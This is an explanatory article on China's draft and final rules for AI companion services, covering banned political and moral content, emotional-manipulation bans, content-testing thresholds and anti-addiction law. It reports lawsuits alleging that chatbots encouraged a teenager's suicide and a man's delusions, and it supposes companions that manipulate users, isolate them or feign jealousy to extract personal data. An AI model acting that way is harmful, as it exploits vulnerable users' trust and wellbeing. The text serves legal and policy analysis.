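# Prohibited content and emotional manipulation bans in China's rules for human-like AI

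## What China's draft rules for human-like AI are

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with their users. The typical service is an AI companion, a chatbot character that people use as a friend, partner, relative or confidant. Article 7 of the draft listed bans on political and moral content, such as threats to national security and obscenity, together with bans on harming the user, for instance through emotional manipulation or false promises.

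The rules' official name translates as the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services, where "anthropomorphic" means human-like. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened the consultation with a notice, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which gave the public until 25 January 2026 to comment by email or post. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued a revised text, the final Measures. Latham & Watkins' client note *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) identifies the other four as the departments for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation. The final Measures have been in force since 15 July 2026.

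Li Qiangzhi, deputy director of a policy institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, wrote an official commentary that was released with the draft. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, an English-language analysis, Li said the rules aimed to uphold human dignity, guard against addiction and dependence, and protect life and health. Li pointed to American lawsuits alleging that the companion platform Character.AI had induced suicidal behaviour in teenagers, and to penalties that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on Replika, another companion app. Li also cited a State Council policy that calls for faster development of companion AI. In line with that policy, Article 6 of the draft encouraged providers to expand into cultural work and companionship for the elderly.

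Li's three aims all concern the user, but Article 1 of the draft listed national security and the public interest before citizens' rights, and Article 7 used the same order.

### The regulator

The CAC is both a government regulator and a Communist Party office. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists it among the offices of the State Council, China's central government, and identifies it as the same body as the Party's Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the CAC's origins to the Party's propaganda system. In 2011 the State Council's general office set up a State Internet Information Office to manage online content and punish websites that broke the rules. The State Council reorganised that office in 2014 and made it responsible for internet content and enforcement. The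 English name Cyberspace Administration of China dates from then. A restructuring in 2018 put the office under the Party's Central Committee.

The office's work also expanded beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 made it responsible for coordinating network security, and two laws from 2021 added data security and the protection of personal information. By the time AI companions became popular, the same office was responsible for keeping forbidden political material off the Chinese internet and for protecting internet users. This partly explains why a single article of the draft rules could cover both.

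### The legal rank of the rules

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) ranks statutes passed by the national legislature above administrative regulations, which the State Council issues, and ranks both above departmental rules, which ministries and similar bodies issue. "Measures" are departmental rules. The State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017) allow a department to title its rules "provisions" or "measures" but not "regulations". The word "interim" suggests that the CAC expects to revise the rules, though the draft contained no expiry date.

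A departmental rule ranks low and must implement higher-ranking law. It cannot add to anyone's duties or reduce anyone's rights without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Article 1 of the draft therefore named five statutes and three administrative regulations as the draft's legal basis, among them the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. None of the eight is about AI. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, observed that China has no statute devoted to AI, so the CAC had to borrow from general laws. It is debatable how firmly those laws support a ban on, for example, "emotional traps". The State Council can also amend or annul a departmental rule that it finds inappropriate.

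When a subject falls under several departments, they must make the rule together, and a rule made by only one of them is void. This probably explains why the CAC drafted the text alone but issued the final Measures with four other departments.

DigiChina questioned in 2022 whether the CAC can make departmental rules at all, because that power belongs to administrative agencies and several statutes mention the CAC separately from the "State Council departments", as if it were not one of them. The 2023 text of the Legislation Law extends the power to "bodies prescribed by law", which seems wide enough to include the CAC, since three statutes give it regulatory duties. Practitioners treat the matter as settled. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI regulation, describes the country's AI rules as departmental rules and lower-ranking normative documents issued under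 the basic statutes.

A draft for comment has no legal force, so the CAC could not have penalised a company for breaking Article 7 in January 2026. The draft's last article left the month and day of entry into force blank. Publishing a draft lets companies see what rules are probably coming and gives anyone a chance to object. The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018) describes the procedure. Departments must publish most draft rules and must generally allow at least 30 days for comments. The CAC allowed exactly 30, counting the first and last days. Departments then examine the draft, sometimes consult again, and decide. They need not publish the comments or explain what they did with them, so readers can compare the draft with the final Measures to see what changed, but often can't tell who asked for the change. The same procedure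 requires rules to follow the Party's line and policies.

### Which services the draft covered

Article 2 defined a human-like interactive service as an AI service that was available to the public in mainland China, simulated human personality traits, patterns of thinking and styles of communication, and interacted emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other media. It did not specify any particular technology beyond AI. A provider was any organisation or individual offering such a service. 贾 and 龙 noted that the wording did not limit providers to Chinese ones, so it could extend to a foreign company serving users in China.

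Virtual boyfriends and girlfriends and voice companions with their own personalities plainly meet this definition, while speech-to-text tools do not. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. They converse in a human manner, and users may well confide in them, but their makers offer them as assistants rather than characters. Geopolitechs described their status as ambiguous and suggested that the classification of a borderline product, such as a language tutor, would depend on the purpose of the interaction, the intent behind the design and the depth of the relationship with the user.

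The draft's scope depended on the meaning of "emotional interaction", which it left undefined and which 贾 and 龙 also said needed clarification. A broad reading would have brought most consumer chatbots under Article 7 and the duties that follow it. The final Measures are narrower because they cover only ongoing emotional interaction and exclude services such as customer support.

### Core socialist values

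Two articles of the draft relied on the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which dates back to its 18th Congress in 2012. In the official English version (China Daily, 2025), four values describe the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four describe society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four are for the individual citizen (patriotism, dedication, good faith and amity). The words are broad, and several of them, especially "democracy" and "freedom", carry the meaning that the Party gives them.

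The core socialist values began as political education and have since moved into law. Article 8 of the Legislation Law requires legislation to promote them. In May 2020 the Supreme People's Court published ten model civil cases that upheld the values, some of which protected the reputation of "heroes and martyrs", according to Xinhua's *China publishes typical cases promoting core socialist values* (2020). In February 2021 the court issued guidance on using the values in the reasoning of judgments, which Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Integrating socialist core values into court judgments* (2021) describes as no surprise to those who follow the court. Lower courts have responded by citing the values more often, but Liu, writing in a Columbia University law journal, found it still far from clear how judges should apply them.

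Article 10 of the draft required providers to train their models on datasets that conform to the core socialist values and reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs called turning this requirement into concrete compliance steps a major challenge. That seems right, because a company can check a dataset for forbidden phrases much more easily than for harmony or amity. Article 6 used the values more loosely, to describe the "ecosystem" that providers should build.

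Article 7 of the draft did not mention these values. The draft applied them to what went into a model and to the general direction of the industry. Only the final Measures banned output that violated them.

### The eight items of Article 7

Article 7 set a general duty to obey the law and respect social morality and ethics, then listed eight kinds of forbidden activity. It applied to "providing and using" a human-like interactive service, so it covered users as well as companies. Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) also reported it as covering both.

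| Item | Subject | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National security, the honour and interests of the state, ethnic unity, illegal religious activity, rumours that disrupt order | Political and moral content bans |
| 2 | Obscenity, gambling, violence, incitement to crime | Political and moral content bans |
| 3 | Insult and defamation of other people | Political and moral content bans |
| 4 | False promises that seriously affect users' behaviour; damage to social relationships | User-protection bans |
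| 5 | Encouragement of suicide or self-harm; verbal violence and emotional manipulation | User-protection bans |
| 6 | Algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions | User-protection bans |
| 7 | Extraction of secret or sensitive information | Neither |
| 8 | Anything else that breaks laws, administrative regulations or state provisions | Neither |

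The political and moral content bans each begin with the words "generating or disseminating" and apply to a piece of content, so a reviewer can decide, at least in principle, whether a single chatbot message is obscene or defamatory. The user-protection bans mostly concern what a service does to a person, whether it harms their mental health, damages their relationships, or leads them into a bad decision. A reviewer can seldom judge that from one message. A chatbot that tells a user "I'd be lonely without you" might be doing nothing wrong, or it might have spent months cutting that user off from friends. To tell which, a reviewer would need to know the rest of the conversation and what is happening in the user's life.

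The ban on extracting information belonged to neither group, because it covered state secrets and, on a natural reading, sensitive facts about users. The catch-all at the end of the list also banned anything already unlawful under other rules.

### Enforcement and sanctions

Article 4 made the CAC responsible for coordinating supervision nationwide, with its local offices doing the same in their regions and other departments acting within their own fields. Provincial offices would have done most of the routine work through the security assessment, a review of a service's risks and safeguards that the provider carries out and files with the provincial office.

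Article 21 required providers to carry out an assessment when they launched a human-like interactive service or added such a feature to an existing product, when new technology brought about a major change, and when the service might threaten national security, the public interest or people's rights. These requirements applied whatever the number of users. Providers also had to assess a service again once it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

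Under Article 22, the assessment had to cover the size and age structure of the provider's user base, how the provider identified users at high risk and when human staff took over a conversation, complaints, and compliance with Articles 8 to 20. This range left out Article 7, the list of bans, so the draft did not expressly ask providers to show how they complied with it. The assessment did cover some of the same ground through Article 9, which barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

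Articles 25 to 28 supplied the other tools:

- Providers had to register their algorithms under existing rules, and the CAC would review the filings every year.
- Provincial offices had to check assessment reports annually. They could order a provider that had skipped its assessment to carry one out by a deadline, and could inspect and audit on site where they thought it necessary.
- Where a service posed a considerable risk or had caused an incident, officials could summon the company's legal representative or head for a formal talk, after which the company had to fix the problem.
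- The CAC would support a "sandbox" platform, a controlled environment in which providers could test new services for safety.

Article 29 of the draft set mild penalties. If another law or administrative regulation already set a punishment for the conduct, that punishment applied. Otherwise, the authorities could issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They could order it to suspend the service only if it refused to make the correction or the violation was serious. The draft created no fines, while the final Measures allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan. Article 29 applied only to providers, so a user who broke Article 7 could be punished only under other laws.

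Penalties under those other laws can be severe. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information statutes, all three of which the draft cited as its basis. A provider whose emotionally manipulative chatbot breached Article 7 but broke no other law would have faced a suspension at worst.

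## Earlier Chinese rules the draft built on, 2000 to 2025

Most of the political and moral content bans in Article 7 come from older internet law, and some of their wording dates to 2000. The user-protection bans have a shorter and more scattered history, mostly in rules meant to stop children from spending too much time on games and apps.

### The list of forbidden content

In September 2000 the State Council issued its *Internet Information Service Management Measures*, which regulate websites and other online information services. Article 15 lists nine kinds of information that a service may not produce, copy, publish or spread. A service that finds such content on its site must stop spreading it at once, keep the records and report it to the authorities. The authorities can close the site or cancel a commercial operator's licence, and can prosecute if the content amounts to a crime.

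The CAC reused the list in its *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), where "ecological" refers to the online content environment. Six of the nine items are identical in Chinese. The CAC reworded the bans on rumours and insults and changed the catch-all only slightly. It also added two bans, on defaming "heroes and martyrs" and on promoting terrorism and extremism, which brought the list to eleven.

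A shorter version appears in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government departments issued in July 2023. The measures cover any service that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

| Subject | 2000 Measures, Article 15 | 2019 provisions, Article 6 | 2023 measures, Article 4 |
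|---|---|---|---|
| Political system | Opposing the basic principles of the Constitution | Same | Inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system |
| National security | Endangering security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power, destroying national unity | Same | Endangering security and interests, inciting separatism, undermining unity and stability |
| The state's reputation | Harming national honour and interests | Same | Harming the nation's image |
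| Heroes and martyrs | No separate ban | Distorting or denying their deeds, insulting them | No separate ban |
| Terrorism | No separate ban | Promoting or inciting terrorism and extremism | Advocating terrorism or extremism |
| Ethnic relations | Inciting hatred or discrimination, destroying ethnic unity | Same | Promoting hatred and discrimination |
| Religion | Undermining state religious policy, spreading heresy and "feudal superstitions" | Same | No separate ban |
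| Rumours | Rumours that disrupt social order and stability | Rumours that disrupt economic and social order | "Fake and harmful information" |
| Vice and violence | Obscenity, pornography, gambling, violence, murder, horror, instigating crime | Same | Violence and obscenity |
| Other people | Insult, slander, harm to lawful rights | Same, with reputation and privacy named | A separate item on image, reputation, honour, privacy and physical and psychological well-being |
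| Anything else | Content that laws or administrative regulations prohibit | Same | Same |

The December 2025 draft kept most of these subjects. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises the draft's rumour ban as covering rumours that disrupt "the economic or social order". The word "economic" first appears in the 2019 list, so the drafters probably worked from that list rather than the 2000 one. They left out the separate bans on defaming martyrs and promoting terrorism, but this made little practical difference because the draft's catch-all banned whatever was already illegal.

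The rules on who is responsible for illegal content changed more than the list of what is illegal. The 2019 provisions distinguish between producers, who make content, platforms, which carry it, and users. None of the three may publish or spread the eleven illegal kinds, and platforms must also remove and report them. A chatbot doesn't fit this scheme well, since the user writes the prompt and the model writes the reply. Article 9 of the 2023 measures makes the AI provider responsible as a producer, so the company cannot treat a chatbot's reply as a stranger's post on its site. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop the model from generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

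Article 4 of the 2023 measures applies to "the provision and use" of generative AI, so it covers users as well as companies, as Article 7 of the draft later did. When a user does something illegal with the service, the measures require the provider to respond, for example with a warning or a suspension, keep records, and report the user.

### Core socialist values become a duty

In 2019 the CAC only encouraged producers to promote the core socialist values, in a list of desirable content that also included publicity for the Party's policies. The CAC's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), which covered deepfakes and other synthetic media, listed promoting the values among its aims. The April 2023 consultation version of the generative AI measures required AI-generated content to embody the values, according to Hong Kong Free Press'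 *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023).

The final text of July 2023 kept the duty in slightly different words. Article 4 opens with the instruction to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and lists the forbidden content in the same item. An AI companion that ran on a generative model was already subject to this duty when the CAC published the draft in December 2025, so the omission of the values from Article 7 of the draft didn't exempt it.

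The 2023 measures included no way to measure compliance with this duty. The technical standards that followed set tests for forbidden content instead.

### How the duty became a test

Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and a filing. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that turns general legal duties into tests, published the assessment method on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Providers can do the assessment themselves or hire an outside body, and they submit the report with their filing.

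The test is built on a list of 31 risks in five groups, which correspond to the five items of Article 4:

- Eight risks come under the heading of violating the core socialist values. They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, region or sex.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
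- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their reputation, privacy and physical or mental health.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling.

Under the test, a model violates the core socialist values when it produces any of eight kinds of content, most of which restate the ban list in Article 4. TC260 also defines "illegal and unhealthy information" using the 2019 provisions, which list the eleven illegal kinds and nine more that producers should guard against, such as sexual innuendo, gore and exaggerated headlines.

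Before training, the provider takes a random sample from each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, and may not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. After collection, it samples again and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data with keywords, classifiers (models that sort material into categories) and human spot checks.

The provider also has to prepare a keyword library and a bank of test questions. The library should contain at least 10,000 terms, including 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk. Those quotas total only 2,500 terms, so the provider is largely free to choose the rest. The bank should contain at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers, including 50 for each of the 17 core-values and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14 risks. TC260 recommends updating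 the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions that it should refuse, and the other contains questions that it should answer. The provider then draws random samples and compares the results with these thresholds:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
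| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of them |
| The model's answers, reviewed by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| The model's answers, reviewed by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
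| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics. The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The model can refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300. In the main test, it also has to discuss these subjects without producing any of the forbidden content.

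TC260 applies the 90% pass rate to what the model produces before any other processing, so a provider can add filters that catch some of the failing answers before they reach a user. On its own, the rate looks lenient for content that the law bans outright, since a model could fail 100 questions out of 1,000. All 31 risks count equally, so an answer that incites separatism lowers the score no more than one that breaches business ethics. Passing the test doesn't make the failing answers legal, and the duty to stop and remove illegal output continues after filing.

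The assessment report records a separate result for each requirement, with evidence. If the provider does its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. A provider that falls short must explain why and describe how it plans to comply. The overall conclusion can be that the service meets the requirements fully, partly or not at all, and the document doesn't specify which conclusion the CAC will accept.

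### The national standard of 2025

In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, eight weeks before the CAC published the draft. SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 31 risks, the question banks and all the thresholds in the table above. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction states that it supports the filing process, so providers that want to file have good reason to follow it.

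The revision made parts of the test less rigid. The 90% pass rate for answers is still a requirement in the main text, but the risk list and most of the testing method are now in appendices marked as reference material. In 2024, TC260 had told providers to take action, such as suspending the service, against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard lets each provider set its own number, as long as it publishes the rule. Other parts of the standard are stricter. People must now review 4,000 items of training data for each medium, such as text or video, and the question banks must cover every language the service supports.

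Companies that have to pass the test helped to write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which also makes AI companions. In a note to its translation of the SAMR standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it was unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

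The larger gap for AI companions is that the test's 31 risks don't include manipulation or emotional dependence. The closest risk to the user-protection bans is harm to another person's physical or mental health, which needs only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 or more. The test also scores individual answers to prepared questions, so it doesn't measure how a companion affects a lonely user over several months. A company could therefore meet every threshold with a chatbot that begs its users not to log off. TC260 has since begun work on a separate standard for human-like services.

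### Rules against addiction

China's best-known rules on digital addiction concern video games. Since September 2021, companies may let minors play online games only between 8 and 9 in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. A company can apply this rule by checking the player's age and the time, without judging anyone's state of mind. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) places the gaming limits in a longer series of measures against youth addiction. The series includes a ban on phones during school and a requirement that mobile internet providers offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on.

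Minor modes are one example of how these measures became stricter. The 2019 provisions only encouraged platforms to develop them. By 2022, they were required under the rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what users see in a feed or search results. According to 解 and colleagues, these modes must limit both the type of content minors see and the time they spend on the service.

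Article 8 of the 2022 rules is much closer to Article 7 of the draft. It forbids providers to set up algorithms that induce users to become addicted or to spend too much. The ban protects adults as well as children and covers product design, whereas the gaming rule only limits hours. It may have covered AI companions from the start, because 解 and colleagues list content-generating algorithms among those the 2022 rules regulate. In practice, the ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because the rules do not define addiction and a user can return to a product every day because it is useful.

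The 2023 measures on generative AI took a narrower approach. Article 10 requires effective steps to prevent minors from relying too heavily on generative AI or becoming addicted to it, but does not cover adults. Singer and Sheehan describe this as a vague call without details or follow-up enforcement. The TC260 document of 2024 did add a little detail by requiring providers to let guardians set anti-addiction measures for minors, and the national standard gives a limit on usage time as an example. The standard also bars providers from selling minors paid services that don't suit their legal capacity. Assessors check compliance by looking for the guardian controls in the interface, so they don't measure whether children become dependent on the service.

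The State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, in force since 1 January 2024, strengthened the legal basis for that protection. They forbid companies from offering minors products and services that induce addiction, and require them to change any features that might cause it. Games, live-streaming, video and social networking services must have a minor mode, with controls that let guardians manage time and spending.

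These rules dealt with addiction, time and money, and none of them mentioned emotional manipulation. The closest provision, in Article 4 of the 2023 measures, forbids endangering the physical and psychological well-being of others but gives no examples of how an AI service might do that.

### The Character.AI case and the Safety Governance Framework

Chinese policy writers took their examples largely from abroad. In the best-known case, a teenager in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. According to Singer and Sheehan, his mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that her son had become deeply attached to the character and that it had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties had settled by late February 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

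The content tests would probably miss the harm the mother alleged. Developers can train a classifier to recognise explicit encouragement of suicide, but subtle encouragement may consist of messages that each look harmless.

Singer and Sheehan report that discussions in Chinese policy circles frequently cite the case, although no incident in China had received comparable publicity. Li Qiangzhi's official commentary on the draft cites it, for example. 贾 and 龙 wrote that media reports of extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent. Singer and Sheehan also describe a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself, but they don't claim that it had the same influence in China.

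By their account, the attention to Character.AI led TC260 to include such harms in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. The framework, a guidance document on AI risks and possible responses, lists "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" as a risk, along with these products' power to influence what users do. Unlike the addiction clause of the 2023 measures, it does not exclude adults. The question banks for TC260's own content tests did not measure this danger. The draft rules followed three months after the framework.

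The government had meanwhile been promoting the same kind of product. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董慧娟 and 汪彬, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, traces this support to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for intelligent assistants capable of emotional interaction. This history makes an outright ban on AI companions unlikely and helps explain why the CAC chose to regulate how they behave.

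Article 1 of the draft cited both strands of earlier law. 贾 and 龙 list the 2000 Measures and the regulations on minors online among its legal bases. Both are State Council regulations, so the content bans and the protection of children were based on specific, higher-ranking rules. The protection of adults was based mainly on general statutes, because the 2022 ban on addictive algorithms is only a departmental rule and the Safety Governance Framework is not law.

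## Political and moral content bans in the December 2025 draft

Items 1, 2, 3 and 7 of Article 7 banned eleven kinds of content or conduct without defining them. To learn what an AI companion could not tell a user, a provider had to look up each term in other laws. Obscenity and state secrets have statutory definitions that courts and officials apply routinely, while the honour of the state has no definition. Most of the other terms fall between these two extremes.

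### National security, the state's honour and ethnic unity

The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security so broadly that few public questions fall outside it. The definition covers the state's political power, sovereignty, unity and territory, the welfare of the people, sustainable economic and social development, and the state's "other major interests". The Criminal Law sets out more specific offences, including inciting separatism and inciting subversion. Inciting subversion carries up to five years in prison, or more for ringleaders and in grave cases. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years for it, largely because of essays he had published online.

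A companion that urged its user to support independence for Tibet would plainly breach this ban, but the ban's outer limit is much less certain, partly because officials keep identifying new threats. In December 2023, the Ministry of State Security treated attempts to talk down China's economy as a security matter. Item 1 did not specify how far an AI companion could agree with a user who complained about the economy after losing a job.

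"National honour and interests" is even vaguer. Article 54 of the Constitution obliges citizens to protect the honour of the motherland but doesn't define it. Separate laws protect the flag, the emblem and the anthem, and publicly insulting any of them can bring up to three years in prison. Beyond those symbols, officials decide case by case. In 2023 the Beijing authorities imposed penalties of more than 14 million yuan on a comedy company after one of its comedians used a military slogan in a joke about stray dogs. A provider whose characters tell jokes could not have predicted from the text of any law that such a joke would be penalised, or by how much.

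Ethnic unity is a little better defined. The Constitution forbids acts that undermine it, and the Criminal Law punishes inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination with up to ten years in prison in the most serious cases. A reviewer can use that offence to judge slurs and calls for violence. "Undermining unity" is broader, though, and could cover criticism of government policies such as replacing Mongolian with Mandarin in schools. The legislature was considering a separate law on promoting ethnic unity when the CAC published the draft.

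### Illegal religious activities

China has detailed rules on religious practice but no definition of an illegal religious activity. The State Council's Regulations on Religious Affairs, revised in 2017, recognise freedom of belief but control where people may worship together and who may lead them. Under Article 40, group religious activities must generally take place at registered venues and be led by clergy or other qualified people. Article 41 bars organisations other than religious bodies, religious schools and religious venues from holding such activities, unless the authorities have designated a temporary site. Article 71 penalises anyone who "provides conditions" for unlawful religious activities, a term it does not define but which presumably covers whatever breaches the other articles.

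The rules are stricter online. Under the Measures for the Administration of Internet Religious Information Services, in force since March 2022, an organisation needs a licence to offer the public information about religious doctrine, knowledge, culture or activities. Licensed religious bodies, schools, temples and churches may publish sermons, but only on websites or apps they have built themselves. Article 17 forbids everyone else to preach or organise religious activities on the internet. *China Issues Regulations on Online Conduct of Religious Clergy* (Luo, 2025) describes a further code for clergy, which bars them from holding worship through live streams, online meetings or WeChat groups and requires them to use generative AI lawfully.

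Suppose a woman belongs to a Protestant house church, a congregation not registered with the state. She has set up her AI companion as a kind, retired pastor, and she asks it to lead a prayer meeting.

A believer who uses the chatbot alone has a good argument that her use is lawful, because Article 40 concerns group activity. But Article 17's ban on online preaching applies to an audience of any size, and the provider offers its app to the public without a religious licence. A short prayer may not count as preaching, but a character playing a pastor would probably soon begin to explain scripture, which would put the provider at risk of breaking the ban.

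If ten friends have gathered round her phone, the legal position is much clearer, because they are holding a group religious activity at an unregistered place. The provider could be liable for providing the conditions for it, and the penalty is a warning or, in serious cases, a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan. The internet measures also ban content in which someone poses as clergy. It is unclear whether a fictional pastor counts as posing as clergy, because the woman knows she is talking to software. The regulations' penalty for false clergy, a fine of up to 10,000 yuan, is written for human impostors.

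The provider might never learn that the friends were there, so it would have a strong reason to make the character decline in both situations. Registering the congregation wouldn't change that, since the app would still lack a licence. The draft oddly banned *content* that carries out illegal religious activities, as if a message could itself be an act of worship, though that is more or less true of a prayer led by a chatbot.

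### Rumours that disrupt economic and social order

No Chinese statute defines a rumour. The Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which deals with offences too minor for a criminal trial, lets police detain people for up to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours to disturb public order. The Criminal Law has narrower offences, including false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters and police incidents, and false information that disrupts securities or futures trading. The trading offence gives the clearest indication of what "economic order" means.

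The difficult cases involve statements that are partly true or that nobody can yet check. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about what he believed were SARS cases. Later that month, the Supreme People's Court published a commentary arguing that inaccurate information should be tolerated if the speaker meant no harm and caused none. The police withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of Covid-19.

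The idea of a rumour doesn't fit chatbots very well, partly because language models regularly produce false statements that nobody intended. Item 1 kept the requirement that a rumour disrupt order, so on a fair reading it didn't cover most mistakes in private conversation. A companion chatbot that wrongly tells one user that a local bank is failing has not disturbed public order, though it might if it gave thousands of users the same answer in separate chats, or if that one user posted it.

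### Obscenity, gambling, violence and incitement to crime

Article 367 of the Criminal Law defines obscene materials as those that describe sexual acts in concrete detail or explicitly promote pornography. It exempts scientific works on physiology and medicine, and literature and art that have erotic content but also artistic value. This is one of the firmest definitions behind the draft, although examiners still have to judge each item. Lei Jiamao, a lawyer quoted in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026), said much AI-generated sexual content may not reach the criminal threshold but can still seriously harm minors. The draft used the legal term for obscenity, so flirtation and mild erotica between an AI companion and an adult were probably outside item 2.

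Gambling also has a workable definition. The Criminal Law punishes people who organise gambling for profit, make a living from it or run a casino, and the Supreme People's Court has excluded games among friends for small stakes. Item 2, however, banned content that promotes gambling, rather than gambling itself. A companion that sends its user to an illegal betting site clearly promotes gambling, but one that plays poker for imaginary chips probably doesn't.

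Violence is the least defined of the four subjects. Chinese laws on publishing, film and the protection of minors all forbid violent content in some form without defining how much is allowed. The word "promoting" again leaves room for a character to discuss a war or narrate a detective story. But item 2 had no exemption for fiction like the one obscenity law has for works of artistic value, which would matter to users who write adventure stories with a companion.

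Item 2 banned content that incites crime, regardless of anyone's intent. This avoided a difficulty in applying the Criminal Law to chatbots. Article 29 treats a person who incites a crime as a participant in it, and Article 295 separately punishes teaching others how to commit crimes, but both require a person who acts intentionally. A chatbot cannot be a defendant, and a court could hardly convict its developers of incitement for an answer they neither wanted nor foresaw.

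### Insult and defamation

The Civil Code defines reputation as society's assessment of a person's character, standing, ability and credit. A false statement normally has to reach someone other than its subject to injure that person's reputation. Criminal liability requires more, and under a 2013 judicial interpretation, online defamation becomes serious enough to prosecute when, for example, 5,000 people view the false statement or 500 repost it.

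When an AI companion invents a rumour, such as an affair between the user's boss and a colleague, only the user hears it, so the damage usually depends on whether the user spreads it. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes a Beijing case in which a user posted AI-generated videos about a live-streamer who had died. The videos gave a false account of the streamer's working life, with 15-hour days on air under pressure and a dependence on drink and pills to get through them. The streamer's agency sued for damage to its own reputation. In March 2026 the court ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation, and held that people must check AI-generated material before they publish it.

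Item 3 of the draft banned *generating* insulting or defamatory content, even if it was never published, as well as any content that infringes other people's lawful rights. Those rights include privacy, likeness and copyright, each with its own body of law. One example is a character that a user has modelled on a former partner without that person's consent.

### Secret or sensitive information

Item 7 of the CAC's draft banned luring or tricking people into revealing *shemi mingan xinxi*, literally "secret-related sensitive information". The phrase has no "and" or "or" between its two adjectives, so it could mean only sensitive information that involves secrets, or it could also cover secrets and, separately, sensitive information about the user.

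The Law on Guarding State Secrets defines a state secret fairly precisely, as a matter that bears on the state's security and interests, that officials have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set period. Secrets are classified into three grades. In principle somebody can check whether a document is classified, but a soldier telling an AI companion about a posting is unlikely to check, and the provider can't.

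The Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include health, religious belief, finances, location and anything about a child under 14, all of which people tell AI companions. Article 11 of the draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, which is hard to do without learning something about their mental health.

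The wider reading therefore makes more sense as a ban on tricks, such as a character that pretends to be jealous to find out where the user is. It can't have meant that a companion may never ask how its user is feeling. Articles 14 and 15 required providers to get consent before passing chat data to third parties, and separate consent before training models on it, unless the law provided otherwise.

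### What the draft required of core socialist values

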